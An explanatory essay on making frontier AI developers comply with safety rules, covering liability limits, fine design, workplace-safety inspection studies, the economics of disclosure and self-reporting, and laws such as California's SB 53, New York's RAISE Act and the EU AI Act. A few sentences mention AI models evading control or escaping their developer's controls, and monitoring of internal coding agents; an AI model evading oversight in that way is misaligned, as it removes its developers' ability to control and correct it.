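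Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the company. Trout considered a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Many startups plausibly could not, though OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money if their investors stayed confident. These figures date from mid-2025, before Anthropic's shares traded publicly, and the biggest startups could probably pay much more now.

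Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, had thought judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude that it was not. Trout's gut feeling is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because the race for market share matters more to them. This is only a thought experiment, but it is a reason to doubt that developers decide how to act by calculating expected fines.

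Almost any company would be judgment-proof in the worst outcomes, meaning it could not pay the damages it owed. In a Noema essay, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, and beyond that point the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. In an extreme case, there may be no functioning court to enforce a judgment. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims.

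Weil's remedy is punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where an AI system causes a smaller harm associated with the larger risk. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that this works poorly for dangers that give no warning. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, adds that the proposal might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, and that developers would receive only a weak and noisy signal of what to do differently.

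A simpler approach is to punish the dangerous act before any harm occurs. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a firm stores chemicals in a substandard tank that has a 10 per cent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million in harm. A penalty for the spill would have to be $10 million to reflect the harm, but a penalty for using the tank need only be $1 million, which the firm is more likely to be able to pay. With AI the difference could be much larger. If skipping a safeguard creates a 1 per cent chance of $100 billion in damage, the penalty for skipping it is $1 billion if the regulator always detects the violation. If the regulator detects only one in ten violations, the penalty rises to $10 billion, which is still a tenth of the damage. But a skipped safeguard is harder to detect than a catastrophe because it may leave no trace outside the company.

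### Other ways to make cheating expensive

Lawmakers can set the fine as a percentage of revenue so that it grows with the company. At 5 per cent, a developer with sales of $20 billion would pay $1 billion, and developers with more to gain from cheating will often have more revenue too. But a young company can have much to gain and little revenue. Trout reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was valued at $80 billion in March 2025 and had annualized revenue of about $100 million a few months earlier. Five per cent of that revenue is $5 million, which is trivial for a company valued almost entirely for what it might earn later.

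Daily fines suit violations that continue, such as a failure to monitor agents as promised. If the fine runs from the first day of the violation and discovery is certain, it only has to exceed the daily gain, however long discovery takes. If only one violation in ten is ever discovered, the fine has to be about ten times the daily gain. If the fine starts only when the regulator sends a notice, the developer can continue the violation until the notice arrives, comply the next day and pay almost nothing. A daily fine is also of little use against a single false statement that has already won a contract or secured a launch.

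The state can also ban a model from the market. A ban threatens future profits, so it can deter even a company with little cash, and unlike a fine it stops the model from doing further harm. But it also hurts customers who depend on the model, so the more customers a developer has, the less it may believe the threat. A regulator can make the threat more credible by suspending a model only until the developer fixes a specified fault. However, a mistaken suspension does lasting damage because the developer loses customers to rivals, whereas a mistaken fine can be refunded.

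An executive who expects a $5 million bonus from an early launch, rather than the company's whole $100 million gain, may be deterred by a much smaller personal penalty. The company can reimburse the executive for a fine, but not for time in prison. Polinsky and Shavell still recommend using fines as far as possible before imprisonment, because prisons cost society money and fines only transfer it. They see prison as most useful where the necessary fine would exceed what the offender owns. False sanctions are especially worrying when the penalty is prison, because executives who could be imprisoned over an honest mistake in a safety claim will try to make as few safety claims as possible.

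Compulsory insurance addresses a developer's inability to pay for harm, but it should not cover fines, or it would cancel their effect. An insurer that can observe how careful developers are will charge careless ones more, and Shavell showed that compulsory cover then leads firms to take the right amount of care. If the insurer can't observe this, the requirement can do more harm than good. Shavell's utility, now with $200 million in assets and a compulsory policy for $1 billion, may decide not to train its staff better because the training wouldn't lower its premium. Without insurance, it would have risked losing its own $200 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concludes that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can observe care. He also considers requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets, which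 keeps out firms that can't pay but may also exclude some that should be allowed to operate.

An AI insurer would need to know whether safeguards work, which outsiders have trouble finding out. Trout nevertheless thinks a specialized insurer, ideally one owned jointly by the developers, could do better than a general one. Trout's proposed mandate would cover only catastrophic risks and would forbid each developer to set up its own insurer. It would build on the example of the nuclear industry, which *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes as a precedent for making one party liable regardless of fault, up to a fixed limit that helps keep the risk insurable. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), liability in the United States became so uncertain in the 1980s that vaccine makers, day-care providers and municipalities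 struggled to afford insurance or couldn't get it at all.

A regulator responsible for both Alphabet and a two-year-old startup would need several of these penalties. A fine set as a share of revenue would hurt Alphabet far more than the startup, which may have more to fear from a suspension. The regulator would still need to detect the violation, whichever penalty it used.

### Evidence from workplace safety

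There are still too few frontier developers to run a large trial of penalties on them, but there is better data on workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that officials had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces they had not picked. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the same title, injuries fell by 9.5 per cent after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. Sales, employment and business survival did not measurably suffer.

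The department rated the evidence only "moderate". Officials had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which other firms could have been chosen, so they had to put together a comparison group themselves.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a proper lottery to select workplaces for inspection. The study covered 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over about four years, or 4 per cent at the workplaces that inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07, where *p* is the p-value, not the chance of detection). The estimate is conservative, because inspectors also visited about a quarter of the comparison workplaces in later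 years. In their published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent over five years. They also found that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. Inspections therefore probably reduce serious injuries by a single-digit percentage.

These studies measure what happens after an inspector visits, but deterrence is supposed to work on firms that nobody has caught. Johnson (2020) studied such firms in *Regulation by Shaming*. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. A firm just above the cutoff is much like one just below it, except that OSHA sends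 its name to the local newspaper. Johnson could therefore compare workplaces near firms just above the cutoff with workplaces near firms just below it.

After a press release, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations, and serious injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. An earlier working-paper version (Johnson 2017) gave a conservative minimum of 40, so the exact number deserves some caution.

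The fines alone can't easily explain such a large response. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces in 2016. If a firm has a 1 per cent chance of a $40,000 fine, its expected penalty is $400. Johnson, quoted by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, said company lawyers had told a former OSHA director that their clients feared the press release more than the fine. One flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicized its violations. But Johnson's evidence suggests that pressure from workers mattered most. Compliance improved only where unions were strong, presumably because workers with little bargaining power could do little with the information.

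Publicity may also make detection more likely. Heese and Leonelli (2025) found in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that the same OSHA policy led more employees nearby to report violations. A critic quoted in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* doubted that the effect would last, and pointed out that a firm with a hundred smaller violations might never trigger a press release.

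Some of this should carry over to AI. Frontier developers follow one another closely, so they would all hear of a penalty within hours. They also depend on customers who can switch and employees who are hard to replace. Trout notes in a footnote that more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit when the board tried to remove the chief executive in 2023. They were defending their boss rather than a safety rule, and staff who own shares may prefer to stay ahead of rivals. But the employees clearly had bargaining power, which is what mattered in Johnson's study.

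These percentages come from workplace safety and should not be applied to AI developers. A firm that fixes a hazard usually pays for some equipment or training, while a frontier developer that delays a model may lose its place in the market. Workplace injuries are also common enough for researchers to measure whether enforcement is working, but a regulator trying to prevent a rare AI catastrophe could go years without learning whether its fines had any effect.

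Workplace safety violations are also easier to find. An early OSHA press release described a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, which had to pay $73,275 partly because it lacked standard guardrails and used flexible cords where it needed fixed wiring. An inspector can see both on a walk through the building. An inspector visiting an AI company might find that it had skipped a required test, but wouldn't find out that a model could do something its developer had said it could not.

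## What a duty to disclose adds, and when disclosure fails

Even if an inspector can't discover what a model can do, its developer may know, and the state can order the developer to publish what it knows. According to a well-known argument in economics, such an order may be unnecessary because companies with good results will publish them voluntarily, and customers will then assume the worst about companies that stay silent.

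### How silence comes to look bad

Grossman developed the argument for product quality in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and another economist, Paul Milgrom, published a version the same year. Suppose five developers test their own safeguards against the same attacks, and the safeguards stop 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent of them. Customers know these five figures but not which belongs to which developer. If no developer publishes its figure, customers expect any developer's safeguards to stop 70 per cent of the attacks, the average.

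The developer with 90 per cent benefits from publishing its result. The average of the other four is then 65, so the developers with 80 and 70 both look worse than they are. If the one with 80 publishes, the average falls to 60, and the one with 70 has even more reason to publish. That leaves an average of 55, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The last developer gains nothing by staying silent, because customers can work out that its figure is 50. Economists call this "unraveling".

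Unraveling requires that customers can check the published results and that publishing is cheap. Customers must also notice which developers stay silent and draw the right conclusion. Every developer must have run the test, and customers must know this.

The need for checkable results already gives the state a reason to punish false claims. If the developer with 50 per cent could claim 90 without being punished, customers would ignore such claims and the best developer would gain nothing by publishing. A law against false statements helps honest companies prove their quality, and it might be the only law needed if the other conditions held.

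The conditions for full voluntary disclosure often don't hold. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) point out in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city sends them a scorecard to put on the door. Universities often publicise only the rankings in which they do well.

To find out whether people draw the right conclusion from silence, the three economists had 324 people play a game for 45 rounds. In each round, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender had to either report it truthfully or say nothing. Another player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. In theory, senders should report every number from 2 upwards, and guessers should treat silence as a 1.

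Senders reported more than 90 per cent of their 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of their 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of their 2s and 11 per cent of their 1s. Hiding a 2 was sensible, because players who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average when the sender said nothing. Behaviour eventually matched the theory only among players who learned the true number after every round, and not among those who were shown overall reporting rates near the end of the session. Many players who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as guessers.

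People who rely on safety claims get much less feedback than these players did. A customer who gives a silent developer the benefit of the doubt may use its model for a year without learning how weak the safeguards were.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains that unraveling also stops early if some companies have nothing to disclose. If the example also included five developers that had never run the test, and whose safeguards would stop 70 per cent of attacks on average, customers couldn't distinguish them from developers hiding a bad result. The developers with 90, 80 and 70 per cent would still publish. But the silent group, which would include the untested five and the developers with 60 and 50, would average about 66, so the developer with 60 would do better by saying nothing.

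An untested developer would like to prove that it has no result, since customers would then expect 70 rather than 66. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this. The state has a better chance of finding out whether a developer has a result, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. If a duty to disclose is well enforced, the developers with results of 60 and 50 must publish them, and customers can take silence to mean that a developer hasn't run the test.

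### What a statement does to belief

A duty to disclose makes developers issue statements, but the statements are informative only if safe and unsafe developers say different things. Suppose 60 of 100 developers are safe. An outsider who knows nothing else gives each a 0.6 chance of being safe. The law requires each developer to state whether its safeguards meet a published standard, and all 60 safe developers state that they do.

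If 10 per cent of the 40 unsafe developers falsely state the same, 64 developers make the statement and 60 of them are safe. An outsider who reads it should raise the probability from 0.6 to about 0.94. If all 40 unsafe developers make the statement, the probability stays at 0.6. Where *u* is the share of unsafe developers that make the statement, the updated probability is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × *u*)

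Someone who must be 90 per cent sure before relying on a developer therefore needs *u* below about 17 per cent, and someone who must be 99 per cent sure needs it below 1.5 per cent.

Penalties for false statements help outsiders by lowering *u*, but they can also deter safe developers from making true statements. Suppose half of the safe developers decline to confirm that they meet the standard because they fear a mistaken fine, while 4 unsafe developers still claim to meet it. The probability that a developer making the statement is safe is then 0.88 (30 out of 34). The other 66 developers include 30 safe ones, so avoiding all 66 would be unfair to nearly half of them.

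The wording of the statement matters too. A developer runs no legal risk by writing that it takes safety seriously, so every developer can write it, *u* is 1, and the reader learns nothing. If a developer has to write that its safeguards stopped at least 90 per cent of the attacks in a named test, an investigator can repeat the test. (When nobody can observe the capability in question, safe and unsafe developers can make the same precise statement, and the reader again learns nothing.)

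### When it pays to own up

A disclosure law may also require a developer to report its own violations, such as a month in which it failed to monitor its agents as promised. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a violator will do so. A developer that hides a violation expects to pay *p* × *F*, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If it owns up, it pays a smaller fine, *R*, for certain. It will own up only if

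*R* ≤ *p* × *F*

If the fine is $1 billion and the chance of detection is one in ten, hiding a violation costs a company $100 million on average, so owning up must cost no more than that. If a regulator offers to settle for $300 million, a discount of 70 per cent, hiding the violation is still cheaper on average. If the chance of detection is one in a hundred, the limit falls to $10 million, a discount of 99 per cent.

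Setting *R* equal to *p* × *F* leaves deterrence unchanged and saves the regulator work, because it doesn't have to inspect companies that have confessed. If it inspects one company in ten, and 20 out of 100 have confessed, it makes 8 inspections instead of 10. A lower *R* would weaken deterrence. If *R* is $20 million, a developer that gains $50 million from a violation can confess and keep $30 million. Because *R* depends on *p*, the chance of detection still limits how much the law can deter, even if every violator confesses.

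If the scheme works perfectly except that inspectors sometimes find violations where there are none, every guilty company confesses, so the only companies the regulator later punishes for hiding a violation are innocent.

No real scheme works that well. Kaplow and Shavell observe that the discount for confessing is often modest, even when the chance of punishment is well below certainty. Some companies stay silent because they underestimate that chance, others because they don't realise they have broken a rule, and others because they know their violation is unusually hard to find. The last reason could easily apply to an AI developer if only three engineers know that a monitor was switched off.

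Publicity makes confessing more expensive. Suppose news of a violation would cost a developer $200 million in lost business. Hiding the violation then costs $120 million on average (a tenth of the combined $1.2 billion from the $1 billion fine and the lost business), while confessing publicly costs at least $200 million even if the regulator waives the fine. Confidential reports to the regulator would avoid this problem, but the public would learn nothing from them directly.

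In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) study a similar difficulty on platforms that require creators to label AI-generated content. Viewers value labelled work less, so honest creators lose some of their audience, while dishonest ones may escape the platform's imperfect detector. In their model, mandatory labelling makes the platform more transparent but leaves creators as a group worse off.

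The state can also deter concealment by punishing it separately. In the United States, a company's failure to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release. Early reports can also limit the damage, since the authorities can start cleaning up a spill sooner. An early report could likewise limit the damage from a model that had escaped its developer's controls.

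### The incentive not to look

A developer has nothing to report if it never looks for problems. Suppose a test for a dangerous capability costs $10 million and is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Compared with a developer that customers know hasn't run the test, one that publishes a good result earns $60 million more and one that publishes a bad result earns $50 million less. If the law requires the developer to publish whatever it finds, the test brings in $5 million on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't run it.

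Now suppose the developer is allowed to keep a bad result secret. Customers can't tell whether a silent developer is untested or hiding something, and their suspicion costs any silent developer $20 million. A developer that skips the test therefore loses $20 million, while one that runs it has an even chance of gaining $60 million or losing $20 million, for an average gain of $20 million. Testing now makes the developer $40 million better off on average, which is more than the test's $10 million cost, so it runs the test.

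Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, information about risk is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary. They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can serve the public better. A duty to disclose makes firms reveal the bad news they already have, while voluntary disclosure leads them to test more and so produces more good news that customers can use. They found no simple rule for deciding which effect is larger. Shavell had been more favourable to mandates in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), where he concluded that sellers have too much incentive to gather information when they may keep it to themselves, and that society benefits from making them disclose it.

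A skipped test probably does more harm in frontier AI than in the 2010 model, which assumes firms can't use what they learn to make the product safer. AI developers can, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's tests exposed weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. If nobody had run those tests, OpenAI would not have known to change Astra.

Making firms pay for all the harm they cause, regardless of fault, removes the difference between the two rules in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Customers stop caring about the risk because they know they will receive full compensation, so a bad result no longer hurts sales. But this solution fails for the worst AI accidents, since no developer could compensate all the victims.

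The more direct solution is to require the test as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly control which information firms gather. It can't, because regulators don't know enough. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame, but not whether its smoke is toxic. An AI regulator could require tests for familiar dangers. It could hardly require a test for a danger that only one engineer at one company has thought of, and a duty to publish the result gives that company a reason not to run the test.

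### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), this was the first law in any jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

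For that study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent only to applicants.

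The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, a problem they called "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether any of these conditions applies, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may believe that its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. As with the untested developers, outsiders can't assume that a silent employer is hiding a bad result, because there may be an innocent explanation.

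The published results looked very good. American employers often use a rule of thumb that a group may be facing discrimination if its selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios fell below that threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, did not meet the threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

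Those clients had a financial reason to stay silent. The penalty for not publishing was at most $1,500 a day, or a theoretical $547,500 a year. Publishing a bad ratio could provide evidence for a discrimination case that cost far more. Hiding the audit could therefore be cheaper even if the city was certain to find out.

The city could easily miss violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same material.

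If all 17 violations were real, the department caught about 6 per cent of them, in documents that anyone could read online. It hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Some of this should be easy to fix, and DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the recommendations. The department also promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could help it assess some employers that say they are exempt.

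### Three gaps, and who reads the results

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers who require AI developers to disclose their training data commit three fallacies by overlooking a "specification gap", an "enforcement gap" and an "impact gap". The same gaps can arise when a law requires disclosures about safety.

A specification gap exists when the required information can't serve the law's purpose. California requires developers of generative AI to state whether their training data includes copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book learns almost nothing from that statement, because she would need a way to search the data. A safety law has the same gap if it is meant to reveal dangerous capabilities but requires developers only to describe their testing procedures.

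Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with nutrition labels, which many advocates of AI transparency have taken as their model. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48 per cent of the products in its random samples misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both abandoned random checks. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Both agencies employ many scientists, and measuring the vitamins in a box of cereal is much easier than measuring the capabilities of an AI model.

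Disclosure can fail even when the information is relevant and accurate. Readers may not understand it or may have no better product to choose. Companies may also respond in ways that lawmakers didn't intend. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. AI developers could protect themselves in the same way by warning that every model might be dangerous, and customers then couldn't tell which warnings to take seriously.

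According to Shen and colleagues, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue much more broadly in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that most people find the large volume of required information neither comprehensible nor useful. Federal home loans in the United States come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do little to curb predatory lending. The criticism fits New York's hiring law well. The students looking for audit reports clicked through 19 pages on average, often without finding one, and none of the published reports explained enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply.

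Mandates at least get information published. Jin and colleagues note that most food in grocery shops carried no nutritional information until the law required it. More labels don't necessarily lead to healthier diets, but there is better evidence that publicity can change what companies do. Press releases changed companies' behaviour in Johnson's study of workplace safety, but they were short, came from the regulator rather than the company, and seem to have worked only where unions were strong. New York's law also changed some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere.

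Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is strongest against laws that expect ordinary people to read complicated documents and act on them. It is weaker when the readers are experts with a reason to look for mistakes. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and non-profit groups, who can explain the results to everyone else.

Competitors can be even more motivated to scrutinize a company's claims. American law lets a company sue a rival whose deceptive claims harm it. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over how it presented the pomegranate in one of its drinks. POM lost at trial, but it had examined the label closely enough to bring a case. Frontier developers employ people who could examine a rival's safety results as closely, if the law made the rival publish enough detail to dispute.

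## What current AI laws require and what they punish

California was the first American state to pass a safety law aimed at frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It lets each developer decide how much detail to publish, and therefore how much its rivals can dispute. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that follow it closely and take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has separate rules for the same companies, with much larger fines.

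### A framework that the developer writes

SB 53 covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI met both conditions when the law passed.

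*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in a system card.

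These rules concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice falls outside the definition, no matter how many people it affects.

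The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explained that developers only have to describe "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach, but a developer violates state law if it doesn't follow its own framework. Suppose a company writes in its framework that human reviewers will look at every suspicious session of its internal coding agents within a day. No statute requires such reviews, but since 2026 California can fine the company if it stops doing them.

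If a developer promises only "a risk-based approach to monitoring", an investigator could hardly show that it had broken the promise, because almost any amount of monitoring fits that description. SB 53 therefore makes precise promises more credible but also riskier to make, so a cautious lawyer will recommend vague ones.

Under SB 53, the developer must review its framework every year and can change it at any time. It must publish any material change within 30 days with a justification, which nobody has to approve. Even if Anthropic's old promise to pause training had been part of such a framework, the company could have dropped it in February 2026 by publishing a new version and explaining why.

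### False statements and honest mistakes

Under SB 53, no frontier developer may say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks that its models pose or about what it does to manage them. The law also forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

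Suppose a company tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon, finds that it can't, and publishes that result. A month later, somebody gets the model to help make one. The company's statement was false, but the exception should protect it if its testers were competent and tried hard. If they had skipped the obvious methods, the company might have sincerely believed its statement without a reasonable basis for it, and so met only one of the two conditions.

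The exception lowers the false sanction rate *q*, since an honest developer is less likely to be fined for a mistake. It probably lowers the detection probability *p* too, because the parties will dispute what the developer knew and how carefully it checked, as well as whether the claim was true. Developers have no similar exception for breaking their own frameworks. A company that accidentally switches off a promised monitor has violated the law, although a court can consider the severity of the violation when it sets the fine.

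The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, must not lie about catastrophic risk either, but the clause provides no fine if it does. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A rival developer that spots a false claim can't sue under SB 53 the way POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola under federal law. It can only report the claim to the Attorney General, who may choose not to sue.

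### How $10 million became $1 million

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offence, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models and might give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

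Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, then introduced the narrower SB 53. The committee's analysis describes an earlier version with several tiers of penalties and a maximum of $10 million. An analysis of the September 2, 2025 version by the California Legislature mentions only "an unspecified civil penalty". Amendments on September 5 replaced the tiers with the present cap. In a CalMatters transcript, Wiener tells colleagues, "We establish a penalty of $1 million per violation." The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), written for the final Assembly vote, says the same amendments also dropped independent audits due to begin in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, added the good-faith exception and made assessments of internal use confidential.

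It isn't clear who wanted the lower cap. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to explain individual edits. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error." They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty but did not get it.

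The cap of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it covers. A developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in that much in about 14 minutes. For penalties to outweigh a gain of $100 million, the state would need to prove more than 100 separate violations and win the maximum for each.

The maximum penalty therefore depends on how courts count violations, and SB 53 doesn't define "violation." If a developer leaves its agents unmonitored for 90 days, the maximum might be $1 million if a court counts one violation, or $90 million if it counts each day separately. The second reading would work much like a daily fine and could be a serious deterrent. Developers can't know which reading a court will choose until one of them is sued.

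SB 53 fines developers for failing to publish or report required information, making false statements and breaking their own frameworks, but not for causing deaths. The San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 per life, which divides the $1 million cap by 50 deaths, is therefore misleading. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* points out that Wiener had removed liability for harm and announced this with the words "No liability". SB 53 leaves in place other laws under which victims can sue. A fairer criticism is that SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty whether a developer's broken promise leads to a disaster or harms nobody.

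### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York also adopted California's revenue threshold, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the final version omits the outside audits in earlier drafts.

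The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's SB 53 word for word, but a few differences could matter. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, whereas California only requires them to describe their approach. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. California also lets a large developer submit its summaries of internal risk on any reasonable schedule it chooses instead of quarterly, but in New York the regulator has to agree to the schedule.

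That regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It can write further rules, and large developers pay its operating costs. These developers must also file a statement naming their owners and a contact person. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the fine for failing to file the statement, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day. That is less than New York City can fine an employer for not publishing an audit of its hiring software.

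Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The penalties match New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits and the duty to publish a framework don't begin until January 1, 2028. An earlier text of the bill contains California's ban on false statements and New York's 72-hour deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

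Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are in practice a national standard because developers will offer their models in all three states. This could change if Congress or the courts intervene. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Davis Polk notes that in December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order threatening lawsuits against states with "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws.

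### The European Union

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate models below that threshold.

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act require the provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties began on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers on August 2, 2026.

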